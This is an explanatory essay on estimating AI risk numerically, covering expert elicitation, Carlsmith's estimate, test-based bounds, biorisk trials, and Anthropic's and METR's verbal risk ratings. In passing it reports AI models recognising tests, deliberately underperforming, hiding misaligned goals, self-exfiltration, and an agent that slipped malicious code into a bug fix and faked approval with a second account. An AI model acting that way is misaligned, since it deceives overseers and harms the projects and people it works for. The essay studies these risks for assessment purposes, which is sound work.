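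This substitution could matter a lot. In the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied through the model, the humans' estimates gave a much larger increase in total damage than Claude's, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. If that gap holds elsewhere, the other eight models may understate how much damage AI adds.

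In two models, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, AI appears to *reduce* the damage. Claude's explanation was that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Suppose the most likely number of attacker groups without AI is 10, with a low of 5 and a high of 60, which gives a PERT average of 17.5. Claude might then raise the most likely number to 11 with AI but give a narrow range of 8 to 16, which has an average of 11.3. The average number of groups would fall by about a third, even though the most likely number rose.

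Some of the human estimates were odd too. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They have not yet compared the models with real incident data, and the models assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve.

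### Six probabilities for an existential catastrophe

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI as a whole comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
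| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans and has advanced abilities | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Versions that don't seek power against their developers' wishes are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
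| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could say why the third step should be 40% rather than 30% or 50%. Yet raising every step by ten points (to at most 100%) gives a total about eight times as high as lowering every step by ten points. In May 2022, Carlsmith revised his total to more than 10%. Raising every step by about seven or eight points would have been enough to produce that change.

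The range is this wide only if all six guesses are wrong in the same direction. If each is typically off by ten points but the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the overall estimate would usually fall between about 3% and 8%. But the errors seem likely to be related, because someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve could easily be too low on several steps.

The breakdown does show where people disagree. A reader who accepts every estimate except the third, and puts that one at 10%, gets a total of 1.3% and can see that the disagreement is about the third step. Reviewers who filled in their own numbers still disagreed, with totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

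### When one step makes the next more likely

If two steps each have a 10% probability and are independent, the chance of both happening is 1%. If the second always happens when the first does, the chance is 10%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence between steps.

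A hidden common cause can produce the same error over a longer chain. Suppose half of all hackers are skilled and pass each of three defences 90% of the time, while the rest pass each one 10% of the time. Averaged over all hackers, each defence fails half the time, so multiplying the three failure rates gives a 12.5% chance of getting through all three. The true figure is 36.5%, because nearly everyone who gets through is skilled.

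The remedy is to ask for the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. A hacker who has passed the first defence is probably skilled, so the chance of passing the second is 82%. For a hacker who has passed both, the chance of passing the third is 89%. Multiplying these by the 50% chance of passing the first gives the right answer. Carlsmith and SaferAI both ask for conditional probabilities. But people have to make the adjustment in their heads, and they can easily judge the third defence without considering what passing the first two implies about the hacker's skill.

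SaferAI's models also treat some linked factors as independent. More criminals will presumably try an attack once it starts to work, but the models don't connect the number of attackers to the success rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 100 attempts a year with 2% succeeding, and a 50% chance of 900 attempts a year with 10% succeeding. Multiplying the average number of attempts (500) by the average success rate (6%) gives 30 successful attacks a year, but the correct average is 46.

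An expert's own doubts are also linked, though less obviously. If she is unsure whether AI helps criminals at all, her estimates will probably be too high on every factor or too low on every factor. The simulation draws each factor separately, so it often combines her high values for some factors with her low values for others, which makes the final range too narrow. Lewis and colleagues found a similar fault in the reactor study.

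Murray and colleagues acknowledge the independence assumption. Analysts could add the common cause to the diagram, or use copulas, which are statistical tools that make factors rise and fall together. SaferAI's researchers have done neither because experts would also have to estimate the strength of every link, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out.

### Missing routes and extra steps

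Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one route to a harm, but a government cares about all the routes. If three independent routes to the same harm have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 4%, the chance that at least one occurs is 11.5%. Carlsmith's 5% covers only AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out, for example, terrorists who use AI to make a weapon. People can easily misread it as an estimate of the total risk from AI.

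Analysts can add a "leak" term to a model, a probability for everything they haven't thought of. SaferAI set this to zero for simplicity. Choosing a better value is hard because people are bad at noticing what a diagram leaves out. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues, people saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and divided the failures among its branches. Some people got a version with several major branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, but it only roughly doubled. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

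Splitting a scenario into more steps can lower the estimate even when the scenario hasn't changed. Six steps at 80% give 26%, and twelve steps at 80% give 7%. If the twelve steps are just the original six split in two, the total should still be 26%, so each step should be about 89%. But many people are reluctant to give a string of very high probabilities, so the product falls as the list grows. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. At 50% for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky later named this the multiple-stage fallacy. He blamed it on people's failure to update on the earlier stages having succeeded, their reluctance to use very high probabilities, and their neglect of other routes to the same result.

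One forecast that turned out badly doesn't prove that the 2% was unreasonable. Splitting a scenario can also bias the estimate upward. If someone lists twenty independent routes to a disaster and gives each 1% because anything lower feels overconfident, the chance that at least one leads to disaster comes to about 18%.

SaferAI has rules to limit these problems. Analysts leave out steps that an attacker could skip and steps that can fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. They stop splitting a step when they have good data on the whole but not on its parts. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who judge very small steps may each imagine a different attack, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen.

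### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked SaferAI's researchers in an online discussion why analysts don't just ask experts for the total. He would describe an AI system and its abilities to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it will do in a year. He expected that to be more accurate because experts can allow for things that SaferAI's models leave out: profitable attacks attract more criminals, victims who lose too much money improve their defences, and governments may step in. He also thought that modelling contributes much more to risk estimates for a reactor than for cybercrime.

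SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to think about, and that experts also found it easier to agree on them. Roger thought agreement was a bad reason to split a scenario. If experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the way the model combines the parts, and the model's result doesn't show that disagreement. The researchers answered that people who give different totals may be picturing different attacks. A model also shows which step contributes most to the risk, which a defender with a limited budget needs to know. But the researchers admitted that they hadn't tested whether the gain from easier questions remains after the answers are multiplied.

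Older experiments disagree on whether splitting a question into steps improves the answers. SaferAI's researchers pointed to *Uncertain Judgments*, a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites three studies published between 1988 and 1996 as evidence that it does. They said that the studies they cited were old and might not apply to their kind of model. In a 1993 experiment, Max Henrion and two colleagues found no improvement in accuracy or calibration.

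Roger seems right about the total, at least while the models leave out how attackers and defenders react. SaferAI has the better case on where to spend money, as the reactor study did. Researchers could test the remaining disagreement fairly cheaply by having a random half of a panel answer the narrow questions and the other half the broad one, then scoring both totals against the next year's reported ransomware losses. SaferAI hopes to use both approaches, with the broad answers as a check on the models. If the two estimates differed tenfold, the researchers would know to look for a missing step or route before publishing either.

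### Bands instead of exact figures

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision in their Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework (2025). As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors choose from broad bands of odds that span orders of magnitude. They combine the band with a level of harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels. Touzet and colleagues note that the UK government's National Risk Register uses a similar grid to compare pandemics with cyberattacks. A company can also go through the steps without numbers, as Anthropic did in a 2025 report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low.

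The framework's suggested formula has three steps:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than a figure like 5.1%. With tenfold bands, Carlsmith's total would be "1 to 10%", and most of the range produced by moving his steps by ten points would fit inside. But multiplying bands widens them quickly. If the three steps fall in the bands 10 to 100%, 1 to 10%, and 10 to 100%, the product could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. An assessor who reports only the middle band hides most of that uncertainty.

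Bands also exaggerate some disagreements. Estimates of 9% and 11% fall in different bands, even though they are closer together than 2% and 8%, which share one. Whether a band is precise enough depends on the decision. For the company with the code-writing agent, "1 to 10%" is too wide to show whether the $300,000 safeguard is worth buying, since that requires a probability above 7.5%, but it is enough to turn down the same safeguard at $1 million.

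## How much can tests of AI systems tie estimates to data?

Some of the probabilities in a risk model describe the AI system itself, and a developer can measure those by testing it. Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 test tasks and it never leaks data. If the chance of a leak is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

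(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 test tasks without a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.03%. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could still leak data 300 times a day. The company would need three million test tasks without a leak to lower the bound to one leak a day.

The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who first considered every value of p equally likely would now expect a leak in about one task in 10,000, or 100 a day. The bound assumes that the company notices every leak. If its grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

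### Why deployment isn't just more testing

The calculation applies to deployment only if users' tasks resemble the test tasks, and a test covers only the situations that someone thought to include. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify in advance how a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but that general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings where nobody can list all the failures.

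Repeating the same prompts doesn't solve this. If the 10,000 tasks were 100 prompts run 100 times each, the company has tested only 100 situations. By the same rule, up to 3% of users' prompts could cause a leak every time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that ordinary rewording of a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its default answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

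Adversaries make the problem worse because they look for prompts that work. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the agent leak half the time. Ordinary users, who send that prompt only by chance, would cause a leak with 0.05% of their prompts, while an attacker who finds it and keeps using it would succeed 50% of the time.

The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the test tasks and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other 1,000 tasks are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or 3,000 leaks a day. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The company doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised, so it can't calculate the correction. Using copies of real tasks would probably help, but good behaviour on them doesn't prove that the agent took them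 for real ones. Recognition can distort tests of ability too, since a model could deliberately do badly at a dangerous task.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

Researchers can estimate some rare failures without running millions of tests. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful one a weight:

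weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of it from the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original model. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably produce no harmful ones.

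This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It can also miss harmful answers that the original model sometimes gives but the unsafe version almost never does.

That gives a probability for one prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict how likely the worst of many untested prompts would be to produce a harmful output. They measured this probability for each test prompt, then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. They extended the trend using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict record floods.

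Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful output that only one prompt in n exceeds. In the method used by Jones and colleagues, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n rises tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Then −log Q(n), using base 10, has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or chances of 0.2% and 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts.

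The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by an average of at least 3,000-fold. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so many of these large errors were differences between two negligible numbers. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. The lower rate is an advantage because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

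Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

They also tried to forecast how likely a model was to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. When no test prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's answers to these questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

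All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployed prompts come from the same source, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. The method also hasn't been checked at full scale. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

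Even a perfect forecast of a model's outputs wouldn't show how much damage people could do with them. In its 2025 pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, SaferAI, the nonprofit that built the cyber models, tried to estimate this for one step of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company. Experts estimated the chance that the group then succeeds in creating and deploying malware.

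SaferAI told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. It then showed them five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance of success if that were the hardest one the group's AI could solve.

Of 20 experts SaferAI invited, 11 accepted, two of those couldn't attend, and two more left after the first of two hours. SaferAI also excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question. The published estimates cover seven people for the first two puzzles and five for the rest. They worked in two groups, which saw the same material but held separate discussions. These are the averages of their final answers:

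| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For an AI that could solve the hardest puzzle, Group A's estimate was 47 points above the baseline and Group B's was only 13 points above. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skills, so such an AI would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

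Members of the same group ended within five points of each other on the last puzzle. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. With so few people, we can't tell whether the discussions created the two views or the groups differed from the start. The same two groups were the human panels that differed by 16.6 points in Lorenz and Fritz's comparison with AI panels, so an AI panel whose estimate matches one group's may just share that group's assumption.

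The format may have pushed the estimates up as well. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer for each new puzzle because the puzzles kept getting harder. The question also didn't specify whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once.

Applying the experts' answers to a real AI system requires another assumption, because the experts judged single puzzles and companies report an overall score. For the later cyber models, SaferAI's researchers counted five puzzles missing from a reported score as failures, which brought the score to 20 out of 42, or 48%. They then assumed that the AI had solved the easiest 48% of the puzzles. They called counting the missing puzzles as failures conservative, but it lowers the AI's score, which makes the risk estimate more likely to be too low.

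The pilot concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help. It recommended uplift studies, which measure what people can do with and without AI.

### The risk of an epidemic if AI passes a test

Researchers have tried both approaches in biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasts were for 2028, under various assumptions about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports these medians for the experts:

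| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% for a world in which AI matches the virologists on the test. A company about to release such a model can't treat that increase as the effect of its own release. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, one more may add little.

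The company also can't claim that safeguards would reduce its 1.5% to 0.4%. The 0.4% estimate starts from the 1.25% scenario and applies only if frontier models are proprietary and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and governments require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. A single company can protect its own model, but it can't make other developers or governments adopt these measures.

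The two middle rows are surprising because enabling half of non-experts to make a virus has a lower estimate than doing well on a written test, though it seems far more dangerous. Perhaps the experts thought that AI able to pass the test by early 2026, as the question assumed, would be much more capable by 2028. They may also have had trouble distinguishing such small probabilities.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This error also affects the baseline estimate. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That expert should have raised their overall estimate to 1.5% on learning that AI had passed, unless the news also changed their mind about what the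 test showed.

### What novices did in a laboratory

A written test can't show whether a beginner with AI can do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

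Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

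The result still shows that two of the conditions in the forecasting study were far apart. By mid-2025, AI had matched the virologists on the test but was far from enabling half of non-experts to make a virus. Anyone who had used the test score to estimate how much AI helped in practice would have badly overestimated it.

The forecasters made this mistake too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. The earlier panel underestimated how soon AI would pass a test, whereas this one overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Adjusting all forecasts about AI in the same direction would therefore correct one error and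 worsen the other.

Learning the trial's results had only a small effect on forecasts of an epidemic. The median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again didn't change their forecast. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without it, the respondents gave a median of 0.7%.

The initial 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. AI had passed the virology test months before this survey, so the earlier experts' figures imply a risk of about 1.5%. The new panel gave a fifth of that, even though its definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, which may explain the gap. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to one that has arrived without any visible disaster.

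### Which links now have data

A laboratory trial informs only one part of an estimate of deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the chain for individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti, who also worked on the trial and the forecasting study, considered an AI that teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks. These are the model's main inputs for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering:

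| Input | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who could make such a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those able to carry out an attack who would try in a year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The model also covers biologists with doctorates and people without science degrees, and allows for police or DNA suppliers stopping some attackers. Overall, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% without the AI to about 1% with it. The 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, overlap considerably.

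The trial of novices is relevant to the first row. Righetti's scenario requires AI to raise the share of graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points. In the trial, the 95% range for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. So AI in mid-2025 probably fell short of that threshold for beginners with eight weeks. But most participants were undergraduates, the organisers supplied the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Models have also improved a lot since, and the trial didn't include trained biologists, who might get more out of them.

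Developers can now measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer to a given prompt, even when the rate is as low as one in 10,000. They can often forecast the highest rate among many similar prompts to within a factor of ten. There is some data in biology on whether dangerous answers lead to practical skill, but it comes from older models and beginners. In the Cybench pilot, estimates of this link still depended on the judgement of a handful of experts.

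No test of an AI system can supply the other rows of the table. Records of past terrorism and epidemics give some guidance, but little on how many more people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier. The lack of biological attacks in recent years also puts an upper bound on the risk from the whole chain, as Murray and colleagues note. That bound is loose, because by the 3/n rule even 50 years without such an epidemic would only put the yearly chance below 6%, which is 20 times the experts' baseline.

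Righetti's model multiplies its inputs, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. If the estimated share of capable people who would try is ten times too low for every group, the estimated chance of an epidemic will also be about ten times too low, even if a trial measures people's laboratory skills accurately.

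## Is "very low risk" a better report than a number?

Righetti's model turns its inputs, some of which are guesses, into a probability of an epidemic. Anthropic instead states its conclusions in words. In a pilot report finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) assessed what it called sabotage risk, the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it didn't think anyone understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise number.

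Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 gave the newer Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the main rating stayed the same even though the risk had risen. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose summary had called the alignment risk "low" while a later section called it "very low". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Readers of the uncorrected June summary would have thought the rating had already been raised.

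The nonprofit evaluator METR has also mixed up the two words. In the summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "low", but later in the review it agrees that the risk is "very low". If both the company and its reviewer mix up the words, it's hard to know what the change from one to the other meant in August, since the risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold.

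### What moved the rating

Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, traces it mainly to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In late July, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval of the change.

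Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating as a precaution. That seems sensible, but a reader can't tell how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk changed. Suppose its staff had started at 0.1% and judged such incidents five times more likely if the models were dangerously misaligned than if they were not. By Bayes' rule, their estimate would have risen to about 0.5%, and outsiders could then have argued about whether five was the right factor.

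It's also unclear where "very low" ends. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic's careful definitions of misalignment but knew of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. He was inclined to call the risk "medium", though he thought catastrophic harm in the near term was clearly unlikely. He may disagree with Anthropic about how large the risk is, or only about what to call it.

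In February, Anthropic had at least described the conditions under which some of its terms would apply. Sabotage with serious consequences would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models worked much like senior technical staff, with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 fell between these cases because it could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably, and sometimes worked without a human operator. The two cases show what the risk depends on, but not how close Opus 4.6 was to either.

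### Adding and multiplying words

The August report is more formal. Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after safeguards have done what they can. The assessment focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and on eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or a model copying itself out of the company's control. The total has three parts:

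risk = harm through the eight routes + harm through other routes + harm from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately

Anthropic then splits the first part into three types of misalignment. The risk from each type is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

This is a risk model like those of SaferAI, except that Anthropic fills in most of the terms with words:

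| Type of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, across many situations | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, only in particular contexts | No separate rating | "Low" | "Likely" |

Readers can't multiply these phrases to get an overall probability. In the second row, suppose "somewhat likely" means that safeguards work 60% of the time and fail 40% of the time. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance that this kind of misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is 2%. If it means one in 10,000, the chance is 0.004%. Both are ordinary uses of "very unlikely", yet the results differ by a factor of 500, and neither includes an estimate of the harm.

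Mowshowitz also doubts the "somewhat likely". Anthropic would be unaware of this type of misalignment only if its tests had missed it, and a company that has missed a problem is poorly placed to stop it. The same worry applies to much of the rest of the argument, which relies on the claim that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if models lack these capabilities and 2% if they have them. Many people would call both a 10% and a 30% chance that models have them "unlikely", but the overall risk is about 0.2% in the first case and about 0.6% in the second.

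The addition also has a problem, because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz concludes that the total was at least "low" all along, and that Anthropic was wrong to suggest its arguments still supported "very low". Perhaps Anthropic meant something different by "low" in the two places. If Anthropic had used numbers, it would probably have noticed the problem, since few people would write a total of 0.1 when one of the parts is 0.5.

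### What METR agreed with

Outside reviewers can check an argument even if it contains no numbers. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers graded the reasoning and information behind the February claims about Opus 4.6 and recorded whether they agreed with the claims. They agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant issues with the reasoning behind that conclusion and similar issues in three of the four main supporting claims. They were "uncertain" about one of these, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

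METR's two main objections were that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic's main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees. METR also said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

It's unclear how much METR and Anthropic agreed. Suppose Anthropic's staff thought there was a 2% chance that the model had dangerous goals and a 5% chance that tests would miss such goals. The chance that it had dangerous goals and passed the tests would then be 0.1%. A reviewer who accepted the first figure but thought tests would miss the goals half the time would get 1%. Both could call the risk "very low" even though their estimates differed by a factor of ten.

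One of METR's smaller complaints was that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model lacked dangerous goals. A company could set such a threshold without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It could say, for instance, that it would withdraw the claim if the model tried to disable a monitor in one of 10,000 tasks.

METR was harsher about research automation. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support this, because Anthropic had surveyed too few people about their use of the model, offered them answers that were too coarse, and counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before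 automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted "very low" because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported a model automating a whole field.

By the August report, the two organisations had a more definite disagreement. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research at double the pace of AI progress before AI began to speed it up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR could be this specific because the threshold includes a number. That number is a speed rather than a probability, so Anthropic could set it without estimating how likely a catastrophe was.

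METR's access varied between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the review of automated research, METR saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals.

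METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 gives no probabilities either. Wording such as "low" is compatible with both 0.01% and 1%, which would lead to opposite decisions about the restriction on AI in an earlier example. That restriction was worth its cost only above 0.2%.

### What readers think the words mean

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, having assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

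Kent proposed fixing a numerical range for each phrase, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later did this in its reports. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from the reports and say what probability each phrase conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the official definitions. The answers were closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". An earlier American study by Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations varied with people's ideology and views on climate change, but that printing the ranges helped regardless of those views.

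If people read "very low risk" in the same way, they will think the risk is higher than the author meant. The seriousness of the outcome may raise their estimates further. In *Communicating environmental risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe event.

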